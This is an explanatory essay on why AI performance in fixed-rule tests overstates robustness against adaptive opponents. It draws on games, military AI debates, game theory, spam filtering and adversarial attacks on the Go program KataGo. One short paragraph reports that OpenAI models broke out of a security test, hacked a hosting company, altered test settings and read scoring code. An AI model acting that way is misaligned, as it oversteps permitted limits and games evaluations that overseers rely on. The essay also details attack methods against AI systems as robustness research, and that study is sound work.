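# Why AI results in fixed-rule tests mislead about opponents who change the rules

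## Fixed-rule tests and opponents who change the rules

Developers and buyers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually judge a system by its score on a test, such as a game, a benchmark, a simulated computer network or a set of past fraud cases. Whoever builds the test decides in advance which moves are allowed, what the system will see and what counts as success. Armies, banks and software companies then use these systems against people who are not bound by those decisions and may gain a great deal by ignoring them. How closely a system's performance matches its test score depends on what those people change.

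OpenAI Five, a team of five AI agents built by OpenAI to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams fight over territory, is a small example. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) reports that the final version won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 online games against some 15,000 people. It also describes a match in which OpenAI let the audience choose the characters for an earlier version. The audience gave the agents a bad line-up, and they played poorly, sticking to familiar tactics that did not suit it. The high win rate rested on the assumption that the agents would have a sensible line-up, which opponents outside the test would not have to respect.

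A fixed-rule environment is a test in which the tester sets the permitted actions, the inputs, the scoring and usually the opponents in advance, and doesn't change them in response to the system. An adaptive opponent observes the system, or its results, and chooses a strategy to make that particular system fail. A rule change alters what players can do, what they observe, what they are rewarded for, or what counts as part of the contest. Security researchers make a related distinction between a static test, which runs a fixed list of attacks or a scripted opponent, and an adaptive attack, which someone designs or optimises against the specific defence being tested.

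Neither kind of result means much without a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can alter, and the attempts, computing power, time or money the attacker can use (the attacker budget). Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played four professionals over 20 days in January 2017 and finished $1.7 million ahead, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Those opponents wanted to win chips, knew what they could learn at the table, could alter only their own play, and had 20 days. They did adapt within those limits. Scharre recounts that they sometimes found situations that Libratus had not worked out and handled badly, and that its makers then ran calculations on those situations overnight. The win therefore belongs to the program and its engineers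 together, against opponents who adapted under fixed rules.

### What an opponent can change

Someone who wants a system to fail has more to work with than moves in the game:

- Tactics within the rules: a poker professional steers play towards situations the program handles badly.
- Inputs: an attacker plants text in a web page so that an AI agent reading it follows the attacker instead of its user, a trick called prompt injection.
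- Sensors and communication links: an enemy jams a radar or fills its screen with decoys.
- Available actions: an enemy turns up with a missile that behaves unlike any the defence's programmers had planned for.
- Objectives: a force that cannot win battles against drones stops seeking battles and attacks civilians.
- The software or institution that runs the contest: a contestant breaks into the scoring system, or the organisers rewrite the rulebook.

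The AI itself can be the contestant that breaks in. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing*, 2026). According to a summary of OpenAI's later findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI作弊不稀奇，它还懂“抗拒从严，回家过年”*, 2026), the rules allowed each agent to attack its assigned target but not the machines that hosted it. Some agents went on to change the test's settings or read its scoring code.

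### New opponents, new rules and hostile rules

Discussions of whether AI "generalises" often treat three different situations as one. A system may face a new opponent under the old rules, new rules that weren't designed to beat it, or new rules that somebody introduced to beat it.

OpenAI Five has faced both of the milder situations, with different results. It kept winning against thousands of strangers playing the game it had trained on. But whenever Dota 2's developer issued an update with new characters, items or maps, OpenAI's researchers had to perform what they called "surgery" on the model, because retraining from scratch would have cost too much. The developer was updating a commercial game, not trying to beat OpenAI Five. The audience's bad line-up was closer to sabotage, but a crowd at an exhibition has little at stake and gets one try.

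A good result against strangers does not show that a system would withstand a determined opponent. Most people who play a strong program play their usual game, so a weakness that ordinary play rarely exposes has little effect on its average result. Superhuman Go programs have lost to otherwise weak opponents who searched for such a weakness.

Accidental failures and deliberate attacks differ in who picks the conditions. If a camera system misses intruders in one set of conditions out of a thousand, and the conditions depend on weather and chance, it misses one intruder in a thousand. An intruder who learns which conditions those are, and can reproduce them, gets through nearly every time. A test on randomly drawn changes estimates the average loss, but a hostile opponent seeks the largest loss possible within the attacker budget. For example, the US Marines who slipped past a DARPA robot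 trained to detect people chose their disguises deliberately.

A system's failure after a rule change also doesn't prove that opponents can exploit it. A Dota 2 update could cripple OpenAI Five, but no opposing player could issue one, so the need for surgery was not by itself a weakness that opponents could use. It would become one only under a threat model in which attackers can cause the change. Conversely, a system hardened against every known attacker may still fail in fog. The two problems are easy to confuse partly because data scientists use "concept drift" for any change over time in the relation between the data a model sees and the right answer, whether or not someone caused it on purpose.

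Hostile rule changes do not always work. In 1981 Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Doug Lenat, won the US championship of Traveller, a strategy wargame in which each player designs a fleet of 100 ships. The Conversation's *Robots can outwit us on the virtual battlefield* reports that the organisers then overhauled the rules to thwart computers, but Eurisko won again the next year. Lenat retired it only after officials threatened to abolish the tournament if a computer won once more. Unlike a wartime enemy, however, the organisers had to publish their new rules and apply them to every entrant, so a designer could plan a new fleet around them.

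### Games as evidence about war

Military writers made the point about rule-changing opponents early, in response to enthusiasm about AI's success at games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Participants in a workshop at the Chinese Academy of Military Science took the match as a sign that AI could devise better stratagems than a human player in a game comparable to a wargame, according to an account relayed by the American Go E-Journal. The US Army Research Laboratory, describing its work in 2020, similarly inferred from AI victories at Dota 2 and StarCraft II that such systems might help with the command and control of real forces.

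Edward Ballanco, a 2018 graduate of the US Army War College, argued in the college's online journal War Room that if a program can search the possible moves in Go with something like intuition, the Army could now build a tool that predicts what an enemy company will do on a given piece of ground. A Go player has about 250 possible moves at each turn, compared with about 35 for a chess player. The article acknowledges that the Army lacked the ready-made data and rewards that a board game supplies. It had data from only about fifty brigade-size training rotations, and the records did not track soldiers on foot. Its simulation, OneSAF, had no built-in rewards, so programmers would have to invent some, for instance for destroying enemy units or seizing key terrain.

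Others thought the comparison itself was wrong. Adam Aycock and William Glenney wrote that "AlphaGo ain't warfare, and it ain't strategy." The naval-authored *Why AI Can't Win Wars As If Wars Were Chess Games* (Mind Matters, 2019) argued that chess and Go have a finite number of clearly defined states, while war above the tactical level has very few. It allowed that AI suits narrow problems, such as finding the best search pattern for locating a submarine. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) reported that David Silver, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the StarCraft II program AlphaStar, saw no immediate, direct military use for it because the game was too far removed from real fighting.

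Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, quote that line and think it too generous in granting AI some tactical sense. They argue that command needs abductive logic, which reasons from scant evidence to the likeliest explanation, while machine learning has only inductive logic, which generalises from past cases, so more data or computing power would not help. This objection would apply even against an enemy who never adapted, so it adds little on rule changes. It has also become harder to defend as machine reasoning has improved, because it is a claim about what machine learning can never do.

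Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) at the RAND Corporation tried to measure how much games differ from military command. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, they scored ten games and test environments and ten military command processes on ten features that make a problem hard, such as noise, missing information and unclear goals. They scored each feature from 0 (absent) to 4. The median game had 2.5 of the ten features, compared with 9 for the median command process. Every game scored 0 on how fast the environment changes, while the command processes scored from 1, for planning Tomahawk missile strikes, to 4, for retargeting nuclear weapons.

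The scores are the team's judgments, based on documents and its own experience for the games, and on interviews with serving officers and other active-duty experts for the command processes. The games were not rated easier in every respect, since they had a faster tempo and about the same complexity. The bigger limitation here is that the scale for environmental change mixes innocent causes, such as a commander's new instructions, with hostile ones, such as an enemy's redeployment. RAND's figures show that war is less fixed than games, but they do not measure how much worse a system does when an enemy chooses the changes.

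In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses economics to explain why AI's success under fixed rules should not carry over to opponents who change them. As machine learning makes prediction easier, good data and judgment become more valuable, because prediction is of little use without them. By judgment he means a settled view of which outcomes are worth having. Commercial firms obtain both from institutions such as shared technical standards, enforceable agreements and stable expectations about how other people will behave. A ride-hailing company can automate its routes and billing because it has standardised maps and a long record of trips. Video games are an extreme case, with a clear goal and millions of past games to learn from. War tends to break out where institutions are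 weak, so on Lindsay's account it is least likely in the conditions where AI does well. Combatants conceal and bluff, and even people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for.

Once an army depends on data and judgment, Lindsay expects its adversaries to attack both. They can poison the data, or move the fighting to places or kinds of target the system wasn't trained for. They can also avoid battle and prolong the war, because fighting robots doesn't show them how much suffering the robots' owners will bear, and they will look for signs of that elsewhere. Lindsay sees some evidence of this in the US drone campaigns.

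Part of the case is older than modern AI. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme, and in 1985 published his objections, which Lindsay quotes at length. Parnas wrote that fire-control software has to assume certain characteristics of the enemy's weapons, and that if the enemy can change them "on the day of battle", the software is likely to contain "subtle but fatal errors". Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and the Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to make them. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. OpenAI's surgery and Libratus's overnight calculations also needed a pause, which the format of the contest provided.

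Lindsay's evidence is historical and economic, with no measurements of how AI systems perform under attack, and some of the remarks about what AI cannot do have become outdated since 2023. The argument about adversaries does not depend on those remarks, since a better predictor gives an enemy more reason to corrupt its data. Lindsay expects military AI to work where routine and regulation shield a task from the enemy, as in logistics, personnel, medicine and much intelligence analysis, and to some extent in combat limited by geography or custom. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, raised a related worry about COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts courses of action for commanders, and warned staffs against relying too heavily on its numbers.

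Games also have defenders, many of whom design or study wargames. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study commissioned by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, compares wargames with the games that AI researchers use. It found that Dota 2 and StarCraft II are much closer to wargames than chess or Go are. The researchers thought the methods could transfer if the wargame had a simulator that runs fast and that a program can copy to look ahead, because the impressive results all came from very large numbers of simulated games. Training is also expensive. They put a single training run of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, at $250,000 or more, and the StarCraft II work at several million dollars.

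A writer on the Australian Army's site The Cove questioned whether war is as much harder than games as soldiers say. Military planners usually have less freedom than a Dota player and more information, and they break a war into simpler parts before planning any of it. They also get far less practice. A contributor to War on the Rocks argued that armed forces lack the data to train planning tools and that commercial games offer a structured place to collect it. Games can also supply an opponent that adapts, though only by making legal moves. In self-play, where a program trains against copies of itself, any trick it discovers immediately becomes a trick its opponent uses, as Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, told Quanta Magazine.

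Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides answering different questions. Goodman and colleagues ask whether AI can play wargames well enough to help a ministry compare equipment or try out a plan, while Lindsay asks about combat. A computer-moderated wargame is a fixed-rule environment, so AI could plausibly play one well enough for those uses, but that would be little evidence of how it would perform in combat. Scharre holds both positions, arguing that the speed, precision and coordination AI agents show in games would be valuable in war and that their brittleness could be fatal there.

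In 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to make rule changes part of the games. Its Gamebreaker programme, described in Nextgov's *For the Military, Destroying the Earth in Games May Help to Save* (2020), aimed to build AI that finds what keeps a commercial strategy game balanced and then disrupts that balance. The agency hoped to use the same algorithms to unbalance the Defense Department's simulated wargames, and eventually to apply the lessons on real battlefields. But such an AI can change only what the game's software allows.

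## Theory: what a score against known opponents can guarantee

A test score is usually an average. The tester picks a set of opponents, plays the system against each of them and averages the results. Write u(x, y) for the payoff to a system that plays strategy x against an opponent who plays y. With n opponents in the test, the score is

average(x) = [u(x, y₁) + u(x, y₂) + … + u(x, yₙ)] / n

An opponent who can choose freely will pick whichever strategy hurts x most. The payoff x can count on is therefore

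worst(x) = the minimum of u(x, y) over every y that the rules allow

A program's average score guarantees almost nothing about its worst case. A program that beats 99 test opponents and always loses to the hundredth scores 99 percent, but it would score zero if every opponent started playing like the hundredth.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy's worst case falls short of the best guarantee available in that game. If v is the highest worst-case value any strategy can reach, the exploitability of x is v − worst(x). When exploitability is zero, no other strategy offers a better guarantee.

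Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, measured both quantities for 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, most of them entries to two competitions in the early 2000s. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, each worth one point. Two of the programs, PhasenBott and Biopic, won by an average of 232 and 196 points respectively. But PhasenBott lost by 112 points to the program best suited to beat it, while Biopic's worst loss was only 37. If the worst loss counts as much as the average, Biopic comes out ahead, by 160 to 121. But the two measures need not conflict. Greenberg, which won the second competition, had the best average of all (288) and lost to no program in the pool by more than about 4 points.

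A pool of existing opponents tends to understate the worst case, because nobody built them to beat the program under test. When the researchers trained learning programs specifically to beat each of the 43, the average worst loss rose from 316 points to 420. The higher figure is still a lower bound, since a better-trained opponent might have won by more. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability* that researchers usually have to estimate the worst case because an exact answer requires searching the whole game, which is impossible for large games. They train an attacker to find weaknesses instead. A win proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a stronger attacker might succeed. Later researchers have used such attackers on poker and Go programs.

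Researchers now routinely calculate exploitability exactly in games small enough to solve. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this measure because brittle programs can score well against fixed opponents by taking advantage of those opponents' particular flaws. It defines exploitability as the amount each player would gain by switching to the best possible reply, averaged across players. This average is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

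### Von Neumann's guarantee

In some games a player can be safe without knowing anything about the opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in these games

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v

In words, one player has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that concedes no more than v. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* gives the conditions. The game has two players, each with a finite list of strategies, and is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The players may use mixed strategies, which means choosing among moves at random with set probabilities.

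The guarantee can fail if any of these conditions is missing. Some zero-sum games with infinitely many strategies have no value v. With three players, two can gang up on the third. If the game isn't zero-sum, players can still work out their own worst case, but preparing for it may be a waste because the opponent may have no interest in inflicting it. Random choice protects a player only while the opponent cannot predict it. The theorem also assumes that the player knows the available moves and their payoffs, and a rule change can make that knowledge wrong.

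Rock-paper-scissors meets all the conditions. With 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, MathWorld's *Rock-Paper-Scissors* gives the game's value as 0 and its only equilibrium as playing each move a third of the time. Whatever the opponent does, that mix wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third on average. Its average score would therefore be zero against any opponent, including the 43 programs.

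Gadling, a travel blog, describes a French version with a fourth gesture, the well. Rock and scissors fall into the well and lose, while paper covers it and wins. Suppose a player keeps to the old mix and the opponent makes the well every time. The player's rock loses, scissors loses and paper wins, so the average result is (−1 − 1 + 1)/3, a loss of a third of a point per round. A mix of paper, scissors and well in equal parts restores the guarantee:

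| Opponent always plays | Old mix (rock, paper, scissors) | New mix (paper, scissors, well) |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +1/3 |
| Paper | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 0 |
| Well | −1/3 | 0 |

Rock has dropped out because the well scores at least as high against every move. The old mix would still score zero against the old opponents, so retesting it against them would reveal nothing. But the mix's exploitability has risen from 0 to a third of a point per round.

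A player who knows the new list of moves can always find a new guarantee. *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (2024) notes that, by John Nash's 1950 theorem, every variant with finitely many moves has an equilibrium. The player is at risk until they learn that the list has changed.

### Random change and hostile change

Conditions also change when nobody is trying to cause harm, and in that case a test score can still support a guarantee. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1. Let p(s) be the probability of meeting situation s in the test and q(s) the probability of meeting it afterwards. The total variation distance between the two is

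D = ½ × the sum over all s of |p(s) − q(s)|

D is the share of probability that has to move to turn the old conditions into the new ones, and the expected score can change by at most D. If u(s) is the system's payoff in situation s, from 0 to 1, and p(s) and q(s) are the old and new probabilities of that situation, the score falls by the sum of u(s) × [p(s) − q(s)]. The fall is largest when the system scores 1 in every situation that has become rarer and 0 in every situation that has become more common. It then equals the total probability lost by the rarer situations, which is D.

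If a system succeeds in 95 percent of test cases and chance replaces a tenth of the cases with new ones, D is at most 0.1 and the success rate stays at 85 percent or higher. It will usually stay much higher, because it drops to 85 percent only if the system succeeded in every replaced case and fails in every new one. An opponent who presents only situations from the failing 5 percent raises D to 0.95 and cuts the success rate to zero, which is the largest fall the bound allows. An opponent who invents a situation that never occurred in the test raises D to its maximum of 1, where the bound allows any score.

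Accidental changes can be large too, for example when a company moves its system to another country. The bound also assumes that each situation still earns the same score as in the test, so it doesn't cover a change in what counts as success.

When an opponent controls only some of the cases, D cannot exceed their share of the total, so even a complete failure on those cases can produce a small D. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) tested a standard spam filter on 2,893 emails, of which 481, or 16.6 percent, were spam. The filter missed 94 spam emails and blocked 2 legitimate ones, an accuracy of 96.7 percent. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each email, the filter missed all 481. Accuracy fell by only 13.4 points, to 83.3 percent, which is within the 16.6-point limit.

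The same experiment also tested a change in the data that no opponent had caused. The researchers trained the filter on the first collection, from a linguistics mailing list, and tested it on a second, made up of spam and messages about conferences and jobs. The filter did only slightly worse than one trained on the second collection.

### People who change their features

Dalvi and colleagues treat spam filtering as a game between a classifier, which sorts cases into harmful and innocent, and an adversary who can alter the harmful ones. Changing an email from x to x′ costs the adversary W(x, x′), the sum of the costs of the individual changes. The adversary makes the cheapest change that will fool the filter, provided that

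W(x, x′) < the gain from getting through

In the experiment, getting an email through raised the spammer's payoff by 20 and each added word lowered it by 1, hence the limit of 20 words. The filter lost far more by blocking a legitimate email than the spammer gained from it. The payoffs were therefore not zero-sum, and von Neumann's guarantee does not apply directly.

The researchers also built a filter that anticipates the spammer. For each email, it works out which original messages a spammer would have turned into that email and how likely those messages were. It missed 93 spam emails and blocked no legitimate ones, doing as well as the ordinary filter had before the attack. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms, the new filter missed 164 spam emails and the ordinary one missed 408. Both results assume that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, and that the spammer doesn't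 suspect the filter has changed. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the attacker's perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic and proposed studying attackers who have to reverse-engineer it first.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, extended the idea to people who aren't enemies. Their example is a school that has noticed that children from homes with many books do well, and so counts books when it selects pupils. Parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody will read. In the model, the school publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A family with features x then moves to whichever y maximises

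f(y) − c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the cost of the move. Acceptance raises f by 2, so a rejected family makes the change only if it costs less than 2.

Suppose each extra book costs 0.1 and the school wants the children whose homes started with at least 100 books. A family will buy up to 19 books, at a cost of 1.9, but not 20. If the school sets its threshold at 100, every family that started with 81 or more gets in. The school can fix this by raising the threshold to 119. A family with 100 books will buy the 19 it lacks, but a family with 99 won't buy 20, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted. However, families who started with between 100 and 118 books have to buy some that they don't need. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) gives a general form of the rule, in which only people close enough to the threshold find it worth moving.

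The remedy depends on the school's estimate of the cost. If a second-hand bookshop opens and the price halves to 0.05, families will buy up to 39 books, and the threshold of 119 will admit everyone who started with 80 or more. If the price doubles to 0.2, they will buy only up to 9, and the school will turn away families with 100 to 109 books whom it meant to accept. More generally, *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) proves that even when each of two possible cost functions has a classifier that makes no errors, there may be none that makes no errors under both.

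Experiments suggest that a rough estimate is much better than none. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They deliberately gave the method a somewhat wrong cost function, and it beat a standard classifier even when the spammers altered their reviews only slightly. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeated the set-up and found that a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 81 percent on unaltered data to about 54 percent once people could respond, when guessing would have given 50. A classifier that anticipated the responses correctly could reach about 80 percent. In all these experiments the researchers simulated the responses from a formula, and only a study with real people, such as a later field experiment in Kenya, can show whether the formula is right.

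People can respond to a published rule by improving instead of faking. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) models people who raise their features this way, as a pupil does by reading the books. Publishing a rule may therefore help if the rule makes real improvement easier than faking.

### Players with different pictures of the game

Both of these models assume that everyone understands the contest and knows the cost to the opponent of changing its features. Hypergame theory drops that assumption. P. G. Bennett introduced the term "hypergame" in 1977 for a conflict in which each player acts on its own understanding of the game. *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015) describes how players may be wrong about what the others want, what the others can do, or even who is playing.

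*Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as a set of players and, for each player, a perceived game made up of the players, actions and preferences that player believes the game has. Its example is rock-paper-scissors in which one player has never heard of scissors. With the usual payoffs, paper never loses in the game that player perceives, so the player always chooses paper and loses every round to scissors. The player who kept to the old mix against the well loses only a third of a point per round on average, because a third of the moves happen to be paper. The randomness limits the loss even from a move the player hasn't imagined, though the player didn't choose it for that purpose.

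Hypergame theorists use the term strategic surprise for an outcome that is missing from a player's picture of the game. Bennett's best-known case, written with Malcolm Dando, is the fall of France in 1940, when French plans gave little weight to a German attack through the Ardennes. In a first-level hypergame, no player realises that they see the game differently, while in a second-level hypergame at least one player does and can choose when to exploit the difference.

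One branch of the theory helps a player decide whether to gamble on a picture of the opponent. Kovach and colleagues describe a formula by Russell Vane that combines the average and the worst case:

value of a strategy = EU − (EU − G) × g

Here EU is the expected payoff if the player's beliefs are right, G is the payoff if the opponent finds the best reply, and g is the chance of being outguessed. For example, an opponent in ordinary rock-paper-scissors might seem to play rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. Always playing paper earns 0.25 per round if that pattern holds and −1 if the opponent catches on, so its value is 0.25 − 1.25g. The safe mix, playing all three moves equally often, is worth 0, so always playing paper is better only if g is below 20 percent. In a fixed test, g is zero because the opponents never catch on.

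How much hypergames add to older theory is debatable. Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, proved that any hypergame can be rewritten as a Bayesian game, the standard model of players with incomplete information. An action that a player hasn't imagined is rewritten as one that the player believes nobody would choose, because the outcome would be so bad for whoever took it. The two models then have matching equilibria. But whoever does the rewriting has to know about the missing action, so the player who is about to be surprised can't do it. Hypergames are therefore better for explaining a surprise afterwards than for preventing one. Bennett designed them for analysing past conflicts, and Trencsenyi and colleagues found in a review of 44 studies that practical applications often use simplified versions.

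### The objection that nobody has a guarantee

If opponents can change the rules without limit, no player, human or machine, is safe from defeat. If one side in rock-paper-scissors gets a new move that beats everything and always plays it, the other side loses every round, whatever its strategy. It is therefore no criticism of AI systems in particular that some rule change would defeat them, and no test could rule out such a change.

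The objection is sound, and it rules out sweeping claims on both sides. What remains is a question about which changes an opponent is likely to make, what they cost, and how quickly the system adapts. Suppose a rule change costs the opponent C points to prepare, takes L points per round from the system, and works for T rounds until the system adjusts. It pays the opponent only if

L × T > C

The well wins an average of a third of a point per round against a player who keeps to the old mix. If the opponent gives up 20 points to introduce it, they break even after 60 rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, they gain about 333 points against a player who never adjusts, before subtracting those 20 points, but the trick isn't worth preparing against a player who switches to the new mix within 60 rounds. A person who sees an unfamiliar gesture can ask what it means and play paper in the next round, while a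 program written for three gestures can't adapt until a programmer changes it. For Libratus, the poker program, T was about one night, the time its makers needed for their calculations.

Opponents also need time, and theoretical results on how much are mixed. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) proves that the number of queries needed to find the best response to a classifier can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The spammer's problem in Dalvi and colleagues' model is also hard in the worst case, yet their program solved it in under 5 milliseconds per email when changes were penalized by the word, and in about half a second when they were penalized by the character. Worst-case hardness therefore gives little protection if ordinary cases are easy.

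Quick adaptation isn't always enough, either. Dalvi and colleagues let their filter and spammer respond to each other over many rounds, and neither settled on a fixed strategy. The spammer padded emails with words typical of legitimate mail, and the filter began giving those words less weight. When the spammer dropped them, the filter gave them more weight again, and the spammer brought them back. The filter did better in every round than one that didn't account for the spammer, but its performance kept alternating between the same two levels.

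## Experiments with unchanged rules: weak opponents that beat superhuman game programs

An opponent can make a strong program fail without changing the rules. The best evidence comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. For several years researchers have attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, and tried to defend it against their own attacks.

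KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* how the program learns. For any position, a neural network estimates which next moves are most plausible and how likely each player is to win. A search then plays out the promising moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and corrects the first estimates, so the network and search together play better than the network alone. KataGo plays a very large number of games against itself this way, and the network learns to predict the moves that the combination chooses. The cycle then repeats with the improved network.

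Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Without search, the 2022 version they attacked first was about as good as a top-100 European player. At 4,096 visits, it was already much stronger than the best humans.

An idealised form of self-play converges on a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent can exploit the program. In practice, if the program never discovers a trick, neither side uses it in training, so the program never learns to counter it.

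### Training an attacker against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) searched for such tricks in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. In their threat model, the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. KataGo's network was frozen throughout, so it could not learn from its defeats.

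The attacker is a second neural network that starts by playing at random. It trains by playing against the frozen KataGo and learns only from its own turns, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. At first it would have lost every game against the full-strength program and learned slowly, so the researchers started it against an early version from KataGo's published training history. They moved it to a stronger version each time it was winning often enough, and later they also increased how much KataGo searched.

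The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules for computer Go that KataGo had trained on, a player gets no points for territory that still has enemy stones in it, however hopeless those stones are. The attacker left a few stones in KataGo's large territory and kept a small corner for itself. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too and won on points. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result can still change, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

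The researchers then trained another attacker against the patched version of KataGo, and it found the cyclic attack. The attacker first plays a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then closes in on the ring from outside, gradually filling the empty points that keep it alive. KataGo could save the ring if it acted in time, but its network usually predicts victory with over 99 percent confidence, often until one move before the capture. The attacker fills the last empty point, removes the ring from the board and takes a lead that KataGo can't overcome.

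Wu thinks the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for groups that loop back on themselves. Such loops are rare in self-play, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and evaluates the loops incorrectly. People also find these loops a little unintuitive, but they usually understand them after a short explanation.

At 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games to the cyclic attacker. When players take black and white equally often, the most a player can guarantee is winning half the games, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least about 47 percentage points. More search helped only a little. The attacker still won 82 percent of games at a million visits and 72 percent at ten million, where a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. Each of these two figures comes from only 50 games, so the difference between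 them could be chance, but the drop from 97 percent is too large to be.

The attacker beats KataGo but is otherwise a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, and KataGo beats the amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some theorists had expected such cycles to fade in a game like Go as players got stronger, but this one includes KataGo, one of the strongest Go players ever.

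Humans can copy the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the attacking program's games and then played its strategy himself on a public Go server. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the team. He won even after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other top programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. The attacking program did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. The human players had understood the idea behind the attack and could adjust it to a new target.

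### What the attackers had in their favour

KataGo's defeats show that very high average strength can coexist with a weakness that lets a bad player win nearly every game. They are weaker evidence about real-world opponents, because the attacker could practise against an unchanging copy of KataGo for as long as the researchers would pay for. The cyclic attacker used about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's training, or roughly six years on one V100, a data-centre chip. Few opponents of a military or banking system could obtain an exact copy of it and practise on that scale without anyone noticing.

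The rules stayed the same in these experiments. KataGo had trained with every move that the attacker could make, it could see the whole board, and both sides were trying to win under the same scoring. The experiments therefore can't show how much worse a program does when an opponent makes a move that its training rules didn't allow. They do offer indirect evidence, because if a program fails this badly under the rules it trained on, a good record under those rules is poor grounds for trusting it under new ones.

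Pelrine's games are somewhat closer to real conditions, since he had neither the bot's network nor thousands of practice games against it. Finding the weakness took a lot of computing power, but a skilled person could then exploit it unaided. Professionals and amateurs had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness before.

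### Three attempts at a defence

Wu quickly changed KataGo's training in response. From December 2022, 0.08 percent of its self-play games began from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way, and he later added more positions that online players had found. The original attacker soon stopped working. The May 2023 network beat it without search in 94.1 percent of 2,000 games, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues gave the attacker about 50 percent more training, this time against the updated networks, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

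In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then asked whether a more thorough defence would work. They wanted a program that makes no game-losing blunders a human would avoid, and that nobody can reliably beat with little computing power. Go seemed a favourable test case because the program was already far better than people, an attacker had few legal moves each turn, and the main attack was well known.

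They first tested Wu's method, on networks that had received more than twice as much of this training. The defended program never lost to the original attacker. The team then fine-tuned that attacker by continuing its training against the defended program, and its win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent. The fine-tuning used 8 percent as much computing power as the defence, and the attacker only had to vary its old strategy slightly. The 92 percent presumably comes from games with a modest amount of search, because a fine-tuned attacker won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

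The team also found a new weakness, unrelated to rings, called the "gift attack". KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then must take one back. Most Go rule sets forbid any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position, and the attacker arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. This saves a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead, and KataGo's position collapses. The attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, eight times as much search as KataGo needs to be superhuman, and training it took 6 percent as much compute as training its target. KataGo's training had included rules of this kind, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid.

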